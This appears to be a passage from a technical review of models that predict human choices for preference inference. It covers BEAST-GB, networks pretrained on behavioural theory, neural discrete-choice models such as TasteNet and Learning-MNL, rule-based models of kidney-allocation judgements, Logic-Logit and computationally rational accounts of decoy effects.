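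The choice of theory mattered much more. Removing BEAST's prediction from the inputs more than doubled the error, while removing the twelve psychological inputs raised it by only 18%. Plonsky and colleagues then replaced BEAST's prediction with those of other theories, using only tasks with known probabilities and no feedback. The best replacement was a version of cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains. The learner was 90% complete with BEAST's prediction as an input and 67% complete with prospect theory's. They had fitted the rival theories, but not BEAST, to these tasks, although BEAST's developers had earlier fitted it to 90 problems from the same pool. With only 182 training tasks, the learner could not make up for a less useful theory.

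### Simulated choices as training data

To build inputs like these, an expert has to break the theory into parts. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, avoided this step by using the theory's predictions as training data. They generated about 100,000 pairs of gambles in the style of the 2015 competition, calculated BEAST's prediction for each pair, and trained a neural network to reproduce those predictions. They then trained the network further on real human choices, making only very small adjustments at each step so that it would keep what it had learned from BEAST.

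After the first stage, the network is a fast imitation of BEAST. The second stage changes its predictions where people behave differently from BEAST. The finished network takes only the numbers that define the gambles as input, so nobody has to run BEAST to use it.

Bourgin and colleagues compared both approaches on the test tasks from the 2015 competition:

| Model | Mean squared error | Typical miss (percentage points) |
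|---|---|---|
| Neural network, gamble numbers only | 0.0739 | 27 |
| Random forest, gamble numbers only | 0.0613 | 25 |
| BEAST alone | 0.0099 | 10 |
| Competition winner (a modified BEAST) | 0.0088 | 9 |
| Random forest with inputs derived from BEAST | 0.0087 | 9 |
| Ensemble that also uses BEAST's prediction | 0.0070 | 8 |
| Neural network pretrained on BEAST | 0.0053 | 7 |

Pretraining turned the worst method in the table into the best. On the 2018 tasks, a similar network reached 0.0048, compared with 0.0057 for BEAST-GB. But the organisers had already published the answers, so the network's test was easier than BEAST-GB's. Bourgin and colleagues warn that researchers tend to tune their models to a test set once it is public, and that these test sets are too small to support firm conclusions.

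### When there is more data

For a better test, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices13k, which contains about 240,000 human choices across 13,006 pairs of gambles. With 1% of the training data, or about 100 pairs, the pretrained network's error was 0.016, while the same network without pretraining had an error of 0.039. The gap fell to 0.0009 with a quarter of the data and 0.0003 with half. With all of it, the errors were practically the same, at 0.00945 and 0.00947. By then the network without pretraining had learned from the human data nearly everything useful that the other had learned from BEAST, though the pretrained network still reached that error in fewer rounds of training.

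Inputs derived from BEAST remained somewhat useful. Plonsky and colleagues tested BEAST-GB on 9,831 of the choices13k tasks, where it reached 96.2% completeness and an error of 0.00842. They compared it with the unconstrained neural network in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021), which also covers networks trained to obey theories of risky choice. With 176 training tasks, BEAST-GB did slightly better than the unconstrained network did with about 9,000.

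When BEAST-GB had all the training data, removing BEAST's prediction made no significant difference. Removing the twelve psychological inputs as well raised the error to 0.00915. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, emphasises the potential of theory "even in data-rich settings". That seems fair, but with this much data, BEAST's prediction and the psychological inputs together only reduced the typical miss from 9.6 to 9.2 percentage points. The unconstrained network's error was 0.0113, so BEAST-GB kept about three-quarters of its lead over that network without any inputs from BEAST. That part of the lead must have come from other differences, such as the use of trees and a few simple comparisons between the gambles.

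The small-data results are probably more relevant to someone building a user model. A company can run an experiment with thousands of gambles, but few people would answer thousands of questions about what they want. *PsychFM* (2020), another hybrid of psychological theory and machine learning, is also meant to work with very few data points.

### When the theory predicts badly

BEAST already predicted fairly well by itself in the two competitions and choices13k, so Plonsky and colleagues looked at 15 other experiments in which it did not. These used simpler gambles, with at most two outcomes and no feedback, and the expected values of the two options often differed greatly. BEAST was only 36% complete on them, while the best of 53 other behavioural models, again a version of cumulative prospect theory, was 93.8% complete.

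BEAST-GB still reached 94.8% with BEAST's poor predictions among its inputs. This is possible because BEAST ranked the tasks well even though its numbers were wrong. The rank correlation between its predictions and the observed choice rates was 0.82. BEAST gives expected value a large weight, and people in many of these experiments were not very sensitive to it. A learner can correct this kind of consistent error. For example, if BEAST predicts 95% for a group of tasks where the true rate is about 75%, a few trees can lower the prediction.

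The corrections also carried over to new experiments. When Plonsky and colleagues trained BEAST-GB on 14 of the experiments and tested it on the remaining one, it was 85% complete on average. A stricter comparison used gambles that appeared in more than one experiment. For these, BEAST-GB's error was 10% lower than that from assuming people would choose as others had in another experiment. BEAST-GB had evidently learned patterns that were not specific to particular groups.

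### Gambles described in words

People rarely see exact probabilities outside a laboratory. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky (2025) used a language model to turn numerical gambles into descriptions without specific payoffs or probabilities. In one task, option A always paid 1, while option B paid 5 with 23% probability and 2 otherwise. Anyone who saw these numbers should choose B, because even its worst outcome is better than A. But the text described A as consistent and B as suited to risk-takers, so a cautious reader could sensibly pick A.

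The dataset had 1,000 such tasks, each with about 31 participants, who were paid according to the outcomes of their choices. Marantz and Plonsky trained models on 900 tasks and tested them on the other 100. Some models used a fine-tuned GPT-4o, and others used BEAST.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o trained on these choices and on human choices between numerical gambles | 0.0110 |
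| GPT-4o trained on these choices alone | 0.0121 |
| GPT-4o trained on these choices and on 20,000 choices simulated by BEAST | 0.0123 |
| Small network using numerical encodings of the text | 0.0138 |
| Language models asked to choose as participants would | 0.0170 |
| The same, with "personalities" taken from BEAST's assumptions | 0.0220 |
| Regression on BEAST-style features that a language model extracted from the text | 0.0395 |

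None of the ways of adding BEAST helped. The difference between 0.0121 and 0.0123 is too small to mean much with 100 test tasks, but the extracted features did far worse than everything else, perhaps partly because they were crude. For each feature, the language model's output indicated only which option was better, or that this was unclear, so a huge difference in the worst outcome was encoded the same way as a tiny one. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this encoding of BEAST than against its psychological assumptions.

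Real human choices between numerical gambles did improve the predictions, which suggests that some tendencies carry over from numbers to words. When Marantz and Plonsky tested numerical gambles, BEAST-GB still appeared to predict better than GPT-4o trained on the same data, though this may no longer hold for the stronger language models released since. But an assistant that helps people choose holidays or insurance mostly works with options described in words, and the evidence for adding BEAST in those cases is weak so far.

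### What the trained model reveals

BEAST-GB's inputs have understandable names, but its predictions come from a large number of trees that combine those inputs in different ways. Plonsky and colleagues summarise the result with SHAP values, which estimate how much each input moved each prediction. An input can have a high score even if removing it would barely affect the model's accuracy. In the 15 experiments where BEAST predicted badly, BEAST's prediction still had the highest score of any input, yet removing it made the model only slightly worse. Several inputs carry much of the same information, so the trees can use the others when one is missing. A high score shows that the trained model used an input, but it is weaker evidence about how people were thinking.

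BEAST's parameters keep their definitions because nobody refits them when training BEAST-GB, but their values can still mislead a reader. In the same 15 experiments, BEAST's weight on expected value was too high, and the trees corrected for it without changing the weight. Anyone who inspected that weight would overestimate how much the participants cared about expected value, even though the final predictions were excellent. The pretrained network offers even less to inspect, because BEAST's influence remains only in the network's trained weights. Bourgin and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives up some of the theory's interpretability.

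A further problem for preference inference is that these models take payoffs as given and predict the share of people who choose each option. BEAST assumes that what a person values about a gamble is its money, but what the person values is what preference inference is meant to find out. One person might refuse the gamble above because they give the $30 loss too much weight, and another because they need that $30 for food. BEAST could attribute both refusals to pessimistic sampling, although the second person has a good reason to avoid the risk and may be choosing as they would on reflection.

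The trees can't correct this, because they learn only from choices. The Bradley-Terry rule could convert BEAST-GB's predictions into utilities, but these utilities would include whatever biases shaped the choices. A developer could instead discard the sampling tools and keep only the best estimate of expected value, but that would remove any real dislike of risk along with the biases.

These models also predict averages over many people, while an assistant usually serves one person. The 2018 competition had a separate contest to predict how 30 particular people would choose in five tasks each. Entrants had each person's 625 earlier choices in 25 similar tasks. None of the 12 entries did better than assuming that everyone would choose like the average participant.

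## Placing learned functions inside an explicit choice equation

When a learner can override every prediction of a psychological theory, as BEAST-GB can, the theory's parameters no longer describe the final model. Another way to combine theory and learner is to keep an equation that turns an option's attributes into a choice, and let the learner shape only some of its terms. Much of this work comes from transport research, where planners need to know how many travellers will take the train and how much they would pay to save a minute. In a readable equation, the amount they would pay is the ratio of two weights.

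Transport researchers usually start from the multinomial logit model, or MNL. This is the Bradley-Terry rule with each option's utility written as a weighted sum of its attributes. Suppose Anna can take a train that costs 10 francs and takes 50 minutes, or drive, which costs 16 francs and takes 30 minutes. Her utility for each option i might be

V_i = -cost_i - 0.25 × time_i

A minute counts as much as a quarter of a franc, so her value of time is 15 francs an hour. The train scores -22.5 and the car -23.5, and this gap of 1 means she has a 73% probability of choosing the train.

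But suppose Anna takes the train only 27% of the time when she has a heavy suitcase. The equation has no term for luggage. A neural network can add the missing effect, and its place in the equation determines what a reader can learn about Anna.

### One journey, three equations

Learning-MNL, which Brian Sifringer and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds a network's output r to the utility:

V_i = -cost_i - 0.25 × time_i + r_i(other variables)

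The network receives only variables that the named part leaves out, such as luggage and age. Sifringer and colleagues kept the two sets apart because a network that also received time and cost could overpower the named weights and make them unstable. For Anna, the network might add 2 to the car's score when she has a suitcase. The train's score is then 1 lower than the car's, and the probability that she takes the train falls to 27%. A reader can still see her value of time and that the suitcase gives the car an advantage worth 2 francs, but not how the network calculated the 2.

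Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, point out that this design in effect only gives each option a flexible starting score. Anna's 25 centimes a minute stays the same with or without the suitcase, so Learning-MNL can't represent luggage making every minute of travel more tiresome.

Their own model, TasteNet-MNL, moves the network to the weights:

V_i = -cost_i + β(z) × time_i

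Here z stands for the traveller's characteristics, including luggage and trip purpose, and β(z) is the weight the network gives to each minute for someone with those characteristics. With the suitcase, β might be -0.35. The train then scores -27.5 and the car -26.5, so the train again has a 27% chance of being chosen. To keep β from being positive, Han and colleagues pass the network's output through a function such as -exp(x), which is negative for every x. This rules out a model in which Anna would pay to make her journey longer. The precaution is sensible because, in earlier work they cite, ordinary networks trained on travel choices produced negative and even infinite values of time.

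A reader of TasteNet can inspect each person's weights, in francs per minute, but not how the network derives them from that person's characteristics. The journey is not an input to the network, so the fiftieth minute counts as much as the fifth unless the modeller adds a nonlinear term for travel time by hand.

NN-MCDA can bend in this way. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A hybrid machine learning framework for analyzing human decision making*, built it from multiple criteria decision aiding, a family of methods that explain a judgement by giving each attribute its own value curve. They mix the curves with a network:

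U = α × [w_1 v_1(x_1) + ... + w_n v_n(x_n)] + (1 - α) × f(x_1, ..., x_n)

Each v is a polynomial, so it can rise, fall or change direction, and each w is a weight between 0 and 1. The network f takes all the attributes as input together and captures interactions between them. Training balances the two parts through α, which also lies between 0 and 1.

Guo and colleagues wrote the model for yes-or-no outcomes, so here the outcome is whether Anna takes the train. The train saves her 6 francs but takes 20 minutes longer. Suppose both weights are 1, the francs are worth 6, and the curve for m extra minutes is -0.1m - 0.0075m². The first ten extra minutes lower the readable part by 1.75 and the next ten lower it by 3.25, so it is 6 - 5 = 1, as in the plain equation. If α is 0.6 and the network gives -4 because of the suitcase, U is 0.6 - 1.6 = -1, and the train's probability is again 27%.

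All three models can therefore reproduce what Anna does now. They part ways when the railway makes the train four minutes faster:

| Model | How it accounts for the suitcase | Train now | Train 4 minutes faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MNL | It doesn't | 73% | 88% |
| Learning-MNL | The car gains 2 | 27% | 50% |
| TasteNet-MNL | A minute costs 0.35, not 0.25 | 27% | 60% |
| NN-MCDA | The network gives -4 | 27% | 47% if the network still gives -4, 57% if it gives -3 |

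Anna's choices on journeys of different lengths could show whether Learning-MNL or TasteNet is right, though her choices on one journey can't. The crisps problem is harder because more evenings of the same kind could never separate liking from temptation.

The flexibility of NN-MCDA, in the last row, makes it harder to interpret. Travel time enters both the curve and the network, so the curve alone shows only part of what a faster train would do. The choices alone also don't identify α, so an α of 0.6 doesn't mean that the curves explain 60% of the decision. A model with an α of 0.8, curves three-quarters as tall and network outputs twice as large makes exactly the same predictions as the model with an α of 0.6.

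Guo and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean that a model provides an explicit curve for each attribute. These curves show details that a single weight can't, such as the point at which extra minutes start to count more heavily against an option. But a curve describes a preference only if the outcome is a choice. One of their datasets concerns the risk of depression in older people, so a curve for age in those data describes risk rather than a preference.

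Learning-MNL and TasteNet both end with the Bradley-Terry rule, so neither can represent a context effect, such as a slower train at the same price making the original train look better to Anna. NN-MCDA could capture this effect only if the modeller listed the slower train among the attributes.

### Testing TasteNet's weights

Researchers can't directly observe a real traveller's value of time, so Han and colleagues first tested TasteNet on 14,000 simulated choices between two ways of travelling. In the simulation, the value of time rose with income, was higher for full-time workers and was lower for people with flexible schedules, and these effects interacted. TasteNet was given the three characteristics but not how they combined. Han and colleagues compared it with logit models that left out some of the interactions and with one that used the correct equation.

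| Model | Choices predicted correctly | Average error in value of time for new people |
|---|---|---|
| Logit missing three interactions | 72.2% | $2.27 an hour |
| Logit missing two interactions | 72.4% | $1.57 an hour |
| TasteNet-MNL | 78.6% | $0.28 an hour |
| Logit with the correct equation | 78.5% | $0.24 an hour |

Even the process that generated the data would have predicted only 78.7% of the choices, so TasteNet had almost no room to improve. It did less well at recovering the individual interactions. Han and colleagues fitted an equation to the network's output to see which interactions it had learned, and the coefficients were off by 15% on average, compared with 11% for the correct logit. TasteNet estimated the weakest interaction, between income and a flexible schedule, at only about a third of its true size.

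Random coefficient models, another common remedy, did worse. They allow tastes to vary between people for unrecorded reasons. With the same incomplete equations, they produced a statistically significant random spread in the value of time, although the simulation contained none. The missing interactions appeared as unexplained differences between people. Someone who read that spread as a fact about travellers would have been wrong, even though these models fitted the data better than the plain logits did.

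The simulation favoured TasteNet in that its travellers weighed time and cost linearly, with weights that depended on their characteristics, as TasteNet assumes. The test shows that the network can find the right weights when the equation around it is correct, but it can't show what happens to them when the equation is wrong.

Han and colleagues then used a survey about Swissmetro, a proposed magnetic underground railway between Swiss cities. Each of 1,192 people had made nine choices among Swissmetro, an ordinary train and, if they had one, a car. TasteNet correctly predicted 70.3% of the test choices, against 67.8% for the most detailed logit model. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.645, against 0.698. The researchers split the data by choice rather than by person, so the test set contained many people whose other choices TasteNet had been trained on.

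The models differed more in the tastes they estimated than in the choices they predicted. The average value of a minute on the train was 1.34 francs in the simplest logit, 1.85 in the most detailed one and 2.33 (about 140 francs an hour) in TasteNet. TasteNet's average was higher mainly because it estimated very high values of time for more people. Han and colleagues trust its figures because it predicts better. That is some evidence, but a gain of two or three percentage points in accuracy is weak support for raising the value of time by a quarter.

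They had also fixed the weight on cost at -1 for everyone. If one traveller cared about every franc and another barely noticed a 20-franc difference, the network could represent this only by changing their other weights. This might have distorted some of the high values, though the published results aren't enough to confirm it.

The network for the simulated data had seven hidden units, one of them unused, and Han and colleagues could work out roughly what each unit responded to. To check the Swissmetro network, which had 80 hidden units, they instead chose a typical traveller, changed one characteristic and plotted the resulting weights.

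### When a change in one thing changes another

Han and colleagues call a model interpretable if it gives credible answers to "what if" questions about particular people. In one check, they varied the income of a man between 39 and 54 who commutes, pays his own fare and doesn't travel first class. TasteNet's values of time for Swissmetro and driving rose with income, as one would expect.

Yun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling*, raise an objection that applies to checks like this one. Fitted coefficients describe how choices vary with income among people whose other circumstances also vary with income, so they don't establish what would happen if someone's income changed. In the paper's example, income influences car ownership and both appear in the equation. A simulation that raises income but holds car ownership fixed leaves out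 the people who would use the money to buy a car. The man in Han and colleagues' check might likewise start travelling first class after a pay rise, but the check holds his travel class fixed.

A hidden common cause also biases the model's predictions. Suppose people in the city centre ride the train and own few cars, because parking is scarce there. If the data don't record where people live, the model will overestimate how many drivers would switch to the train if they gave up their cars. Constraining the sign of a weight or improving the fit doesn't correct this.

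Yun and colleagues' model, Neural-BSL, learns a graph of arrows between travellers' attributes, such as an arrow from income to car ownership. It fits the graph and the choice equation together, and the graph also affects the equation's weights. To simulate a pay rise, the model changes income, updates the attributes that the arrows lead to, one after another, and then recalculates the utilities. A planner can see both the arrows and the predicted changes in car ownership or commuting distance.

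The graph does not include the choice itself. A traveller takes exactly one of the train, the bus and the car, so if each were a node, the fact that choosing one rules out the others would look like a relationship that needs an arrow.

Yun and colleagues tested Neural-BSL on survey answers from Seoul and recorded trips in London. It predicted about as well as ordinary logit and machine-learning models, and following the graph's arrows changed its forecasts of how travellers would respond to policies. The changed forecasts may not be more accurate, which could be tested by comparing them with what travellers did after a real change in fares or incomes. The arrows come from observational data, so an unrecorded common cause can still make them wrong. Because the graph can't contain loops, Neural-BSL can't represent feedback, such as when a car lets its owner take a better-paid job and the salary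 then pays for a second car.

The objection matters for preference inference because a change in circumstances can look like a change in values. If Anna drives more after a pay rise, she may value her time more highly, or she may just have bought a car. TasteNet would represent the whole change as a change in her weights unless car ownership was among its inputs.

### Rules that people report using

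The models above let tastes vary smoothly, but people often describe their decisions as rough rules. In an interview study published in 2025, Vijay Keswani and colleagues asked people how they would decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. Some considered only whether a patient had dependants, so a patient with three children counted the same as a patient with one. Others counted how many features favoured each patient. One participant was uneasy about leaving such decisions to AI systems because "they don't think like a human" and might have different priorities.

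Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, a paper that appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, built a model that can learn such rules from a person's choices. It works in two stages. An editing rule h first turns each feature of a patient into a score. A fixed rule then adds up the scores and compares the patients:

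P(A over B) = σ( sum_j [h_j(A_j) - h_j(B_j)] )

The function σ turns the difference into a probability. With the usual S-shaped σ, this second stage is the Bradley-Terry rule. The editing rules are the learned part. A rule for dependants might be a threshold that gives 0 to a patient with none and 1 to a patient with one or more. Another rule might ignore a feature by giving every value the same score. A rule can also depend on one other feature, so that, for example, years of life gained count only for patients without dependants.

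Cousins and colleagues derive this form from a few axioms about how choices between pairs should behave:

- The order in which the patients appear makes no difference.
- The probability of choosing A over C follows from the probabilities for A over B and B over C.
- For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another patient whom the person would choose over the first with that probability.
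- The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one alone. A weaker version exempts certain "context" features.

The first three axioms imply that each patient has a single score and that only the difference between two scores matters. The fourth splits the score into one part per feature, and its weaker version lets a context feature change which editing rules apply. If every editing rule is also linear, the model is ordinary logistic regression.

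The third axiom can't literally hold in the data Cousins and colleagues used. One of their two studies described patients by four features with three possible values each. This allows only 81 different patients, far too few to produce every probability. The derivation is therefore better read as a motivation for the model than as proof that it fits these participants.

The data come from two earlier studies, with 15 and 40 participants. Cousins and colleagues removed repeated questions and inattentive sessions, which left an average of 300 to 400 answered comparisons per person. The first study described patients by dependants, decades of life gained, alcoholic drinks a day and past crimes. The second used elderly dependants, years of life gained, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person using 70% of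 that person's answers and tested it on the rest. They also simulated five people who followed rules like those from the interviews.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 89% | 88% | not run |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
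| Bradley-Terry rule with a network for the scores | 90% | 78% | 77% |

(The drift-diffusion model also uses response times, which the simulated people didn't have.)

The two-stage model predicted real people's choices about as well as logistic regression, which has one weight per feature and no rules, so its accuracy doesn't show that the participants used rules. It clearly outperformed logistic regression only on the simulated people, who followed rules by design. The results show that a model with readable rules can predict the participants' choices as well as a neural network trained on the same person's answers.

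The case for the two-stage model then depends on what it reveals about individuals. For participant P4, it gave little weight to past crimes and a lot to dependants and drinking. Life gained mattered only when a patient had no dependants, and a first dependant mattered much more than a second. A logistic regression also found that dependants and drinking mattered and crimes didn't, but it couldn't represent the other two patterns. The two-stage model predicted 78% of P4's test choices, against 76% for the regression, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

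P4's rule for dependants looks like a threshold, but it consists of only three scores, for zero, one and two dependants. Someone who values each additional dependant less than the last would produce much the same pattern. Researchers would need to ask P4 which description is right, or present P4 with patients who have four or five dependants. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that user studies still have to establish how well people understand and trust these models.

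Every part of the fitted model can be inspected, since it only scores feature values and adds the scores. But inspecting it doesn't show how the person's actual procedure differs from the model's. In Cousins and colleagues' implementation, each editing rule must either always rise or always fall as a feature's value increases, so the model can't represent someone who thinks a moderate amount of something is best. The implementation also allows only one context feature per person.

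A more surprising gap concerns one of the rules from the interviews. Suppose a person counts which patient is ahead on each feature, and compares these three:

| Patient | Dependants | Decades of life gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on dependants and life gained, B beats C on dependants and waiting time, and C beats A on life gained and waiting time. No set of scores can reproduce these circular choices, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. One of the five simulated people chose this way, picking whichever option was better on more features, and was the only one for whom the two-stage model didn't beat the logistic regression and the neural network. The circular choices probably explain at least part of that result.

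Cousins and colleagues say that their axioms describe how people would ideally decide, without internal or external constraints, and that real choices sometimes violate this ideal. They leave open whether an AI system should follow the process people actually use or an idealised one. For someone who wants the preferences people would hold on reflection, a model that rules out cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) may be better. But they would probably also want to know about the inconsistency, which the model removes without showing it in the output.

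### And-or rules

The two-stage model edits one feature at a time, but a home buyer might combine several into a single requirement, such as a house under $500,000 that is near either a good school or work. In *Logic-Logit*, Zhang, Ren and Li (2026) learn rules of this kind. They build on research in which people first use simple rules to narrow a long list to the options worth considering, and then choose among those.

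Logic-Logit breaks each rule into combinations of conditions that must all hold, such as "under $500,000 and near a good school". Each combination has a weight, and an option's utility is the sum of the weights of the combinations it satisfies:

V = w_1 × [combination 1 holds] + w_2 × [combination 2 holds] + ...

where each bracket is 1 if the combination holds and 0 if it doesn't. The Bradley-Terry rule turns the utilities into probabilities. The model can also contain several types of customer, each with its own rules.

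With 50 possible conditions, there are about a million billion combinations, so the program can't try them all. It starts with no rules, looks for the combinations that would most improve the fit, adds them as rules, adjusts all the weights and repeats. It then searches for another type of customer in a similar way. In a simulation with three customer types and nine rules, it recovered eight of the nine rules exactly.

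The equation only approximates the psychology behind it. A house that satisfies no rule has a utility of 0 but stays under consideration, so it would still have a 12% chance of being chosen over a house with a utility of 2. Logic-Logit can express a strict refusal to consider an option only roughly, through very large weights. A house near both a school and work also collects both weights, although being near either one satisfies the buyer's "or" rule.

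Logic-Logit's results are mixed, although Zhang and colleagues report that it significantly outperforms other models. When it was trained on 10,000 Expedia hotel searches, its top prediction matched the hotel the customer booked in 17.4% of new searches, compared with 21.2% for a plain neural network. A mixture of ordinary logit models had a slightly lower (better) negative log-likelihood than Logic-Logit. With 50,000 searches, the best neural model outperformed Logic-Logit on both measures.

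Logic-Logit's clearest advantage was on hospital records of patients with sepsis, where the task was to predict which of 14 treatments a doctor had chosen. It was right 26% of the time, compared with 10% for the best neural model and about 7% for random guessing. The neural models had therefore learned very little, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of data describing the drugs. Logic-Logit's rules are at least easy for a doctor to check. For example, one favours a red blood cell transfusion when two measures of blood pressure are low.

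A reader can inspect every rule and weight in Logic-Logit, which is most useful when a rule isn't about preference. In the Expedia data, the choices of the main type of customer, with a share of 85%, depended largely on a hotel's position in the search results. One rule raised the utility of hotels in the top two places. Few people value a hotel for its place in a list, but they may book one near the top because they didn't scroll further, or because Expedia had put the hotels they would like best there. The bookings fit both explanations, so a developer who treats the rule's weight as part of the customer's utility is assuming something the bookings don't establish.

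## Using a network to compute a psychological model that is too slow

Adding the trip to London without coffee to the menu led people to switch from Paris to London with coffee. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, this context effect could only be a change in how much they valued the two trips. Psychologists have theories that explain such effects, but calculating the predictions of one of these theories can take billions of simulated choices. Inferring preferences requires predictions for every menu under many possible utilities.

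De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce one theory's predictions quickly, then used the networks to infer utilities from real choices. Unlike Bourgin and colleagues, who pretrained their networks on BEAST and then retrained them on human data, they didn't retrain theirs on human data. The basic version of their method fits only the theory's parameters to human choices, so in principle those parameters keep their meaning.

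### How stable preferences can produce context effects

The theory comes from Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*. They describe choice as "computationally rational", meaning that people do the best they can within the limits of their minds. In their model, a person has stable utilities but can't observe them precisely. The person has two sources of information:

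- A rough calculation of each option's utility, which equals the true utility plus random noise with standard deviation σ.
- Comparisons between options on each attribute, which come out as "more", "less" or "about the same". Differences smaller than a tolerance τ count as the same, and with probability ε the result is random.

The person combines both with a general sense of what options are usually like, and picks the option with the highest expected utility:

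y = argmax_i E[u_i | ũ, õ]

Here ũ stands for the noisy calculations and õ for the comparisons.

Howes and colleagues give a short proof that a decoy should affect this person. Suppose someone is comparing three trips, Paris, London with coffee and London without coffee, and knows only that London with coffee is better than London without it. Three of the six possible rankings fit this knowledge, and London with coffee beats Paris in two of those three. The decoy, London without coffee, therefore raises the probability that London with coffee beats Paris from 1/2 to 2/3, although it contains no information about Paris.

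People usually have some idea of how good each trip is, so the comparison has to compete with their calculations. Suppose that trips have an average utility of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that σ is also 1. The person then trusts each calculation only halfway:

| | Paris | London with coffee | London without coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy calculation | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Expected utility from the calculation alone | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
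| Expected utility after comparing the London trips | 0.30 | 0.57 | -0.27 |

The comparison makes the person switch from Paris to London with coffee, though their tastes don't change. If σ were only 0.1, the expected utilities after the comparison would be 0.59, 0.41 and 0.19, and the person would still choose Paris. (This example compares whole trips, while the full model compares them attribute by attribute.) The same reasoning suggests that a decoy shouldn't matter when one option is clearly better. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* (Farmer, Warren and colleagues, 2016) found that the attraction effect disappeared when the options' expected values differed greatly, but persisted when they differed less.

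The compromise effect can arise in a similar way. Suppose a person knows only that, of three gambles, the one with the best odds has the smallest prize and the one with the worst odds has the largest. If odds are spread evenly between 0 and 100% and prizes between $0 and $100, the odds average 75%, 50% and 25%, and the matching prizes $25, $50 and $75. The middle gamble is then worth $25 on average, and the other two only $18.75. But this depends on multiplying odds by prizes. If utility were the sum of two attributes on the same scale, the three options would tie. De Peuter and colleagues used weighted sums in all their tests on human choices, so a compromise effect in those tests would have to come from something else, such as an uneven spread of prices.

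Howes and colleagues tested the model on an earlier experiment with gambles. People chose between an 83% chance of $12, a 67% chance of $15, and a decoy gamble that was slightly worse than one of these. In about 20% of matched pairs, people both times picked whichever gamble was better than the decoy. With three fitted parameters, the model matched the observed rates to within about 1.2 percentage points. It also correctly predicted that a control decoy placed symmetrically between the two gambles would have no effect.

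*Learning What to Want* offers a rival account, in which an option's value depends on which other options are available. It cites evidence that researchers can repeatedly produce context effects in the same people, which shouldn't happen if people were gradually learning their own fixed utilities. This seems a weaker objection to Howes and colleagues' model, because their chooser forms new noisy impressions each time and doesn't need to remember the last decoy.

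### Why the model is slow

An observer who wants to infer someone's utilities sees the menu and the choice, but not the noisy impressions in between. To find the probability of a choice, the observer has to average over every impression the person could have had:

p(y | x, w, θ) = ∫∫ p(y | õ, ũ, w, θ) p(õ | x, θ) p(ũ | x, w, θ) dõ dũ

Here x is the menu and w contains the utility weights, such as how much the person cares about price. θ consists of the noise parameters σ, ε and τ. Calculating the first term inside the integral requires another average, because the utility a person should expect from an impression depends on all the menus that could have caused it. Neither average has a simple formula.

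Howes and colleagues approximated them by brute force. Three gambles with two attributes each give six comparisons, which have 729 possible patterns. They also divided each noisy calculation into 120 levels, giving about 1.26 billion possible impressions in total. Filling in a table of expected values took between one and fifty billion simulated samples, and the table covered only one way of valuing gambles, while preference inference has to try many. A larger menu of six cars with 21 attributes each gives 315 comparisons, which have about 10^150 possible patterns.

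### Training the surrogate

De Peuter and colleagues replaced both averages with neural networks. They call the result CRCS, for Computationally Rational Choice Surrogate. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw random utility weights, noise parameters and menus, and calculate the true utility of every option.
2. Simulate the noisy calculations and comparisons that a person with those parameters would make.
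3. Train one network to estimate the true utilities from these noisy observations and the parameters. Training minimises the squared error, and the estimate that does this best is the average true utility across all cases with the same observations. This average is the expected utility in the theory.
4. Train a second network to predict which option the first network would rate highest. This network receives the menu and the parameters but not the noisy observations. The same menu can lead to different choices depending on the noise, so its best prediction is a probability for each option.
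5. Find the utility weights and noise parameters that make real people's choices most probable according to the second network.

Only the last step uses real choices. The earlier steps took about two hours on a laptop for a dataset about hotels and 44 hours on a computing cluster for one about voting districts. After that, the second network calculates choice probabilities directly. Its output changes smoothly with the parameters, so a standard optimiser can adjust them gradually to improve the fit. The optimiser can get stuck at a poor solution, so De Peuter and colleagues restarted it from up to 50 different points.

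The surrogate approximates the theory well but imperfectly. On menus of three gambles, the first network's ranking matched the original simulation's 92.3% of the time. The second network reproduced the original range of switches caused by a decoy, but it was less sensitive to σ. Using it could therefore give a different estimate of σ from the same behaviour than the original theory would.

### Learning context effects without a theory

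Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, deal with context effects without explaining where they come from. Their Linear Context Logit, or LCL, is a Bradley-Terry model whose utility weights shift with the menu:

P(i) = exp((w + Am) · x_i) / sum_j exp((w + Am) · x_j)

The vector m is the average of the options' attributes, and A is a table of learned adjustments. In Tomlinson and Benson's example, a diner normally gives fast service and a good wine list a weight of 1 each. On a menu of cheap restaurants, the weight on speed rises to 2 and the weight on wine falls to 0. On a menu of expensive ones, these two weights swap. Two entries in A produce these changes, one linking price to speed and the other linking price to wine.

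LCL is easy to fit because its error has no suboptimal local minima where an optimiser could get stuck. Each entry in A can also be interpreted. For example, in real data, Tomlinson and Benson found that people picked more expensive hotels when the hotels on offer had high star ratings, though they caution that this is a correlation. However, A adds many parameters, raising the total from 6 to 42 for options with six attributes.

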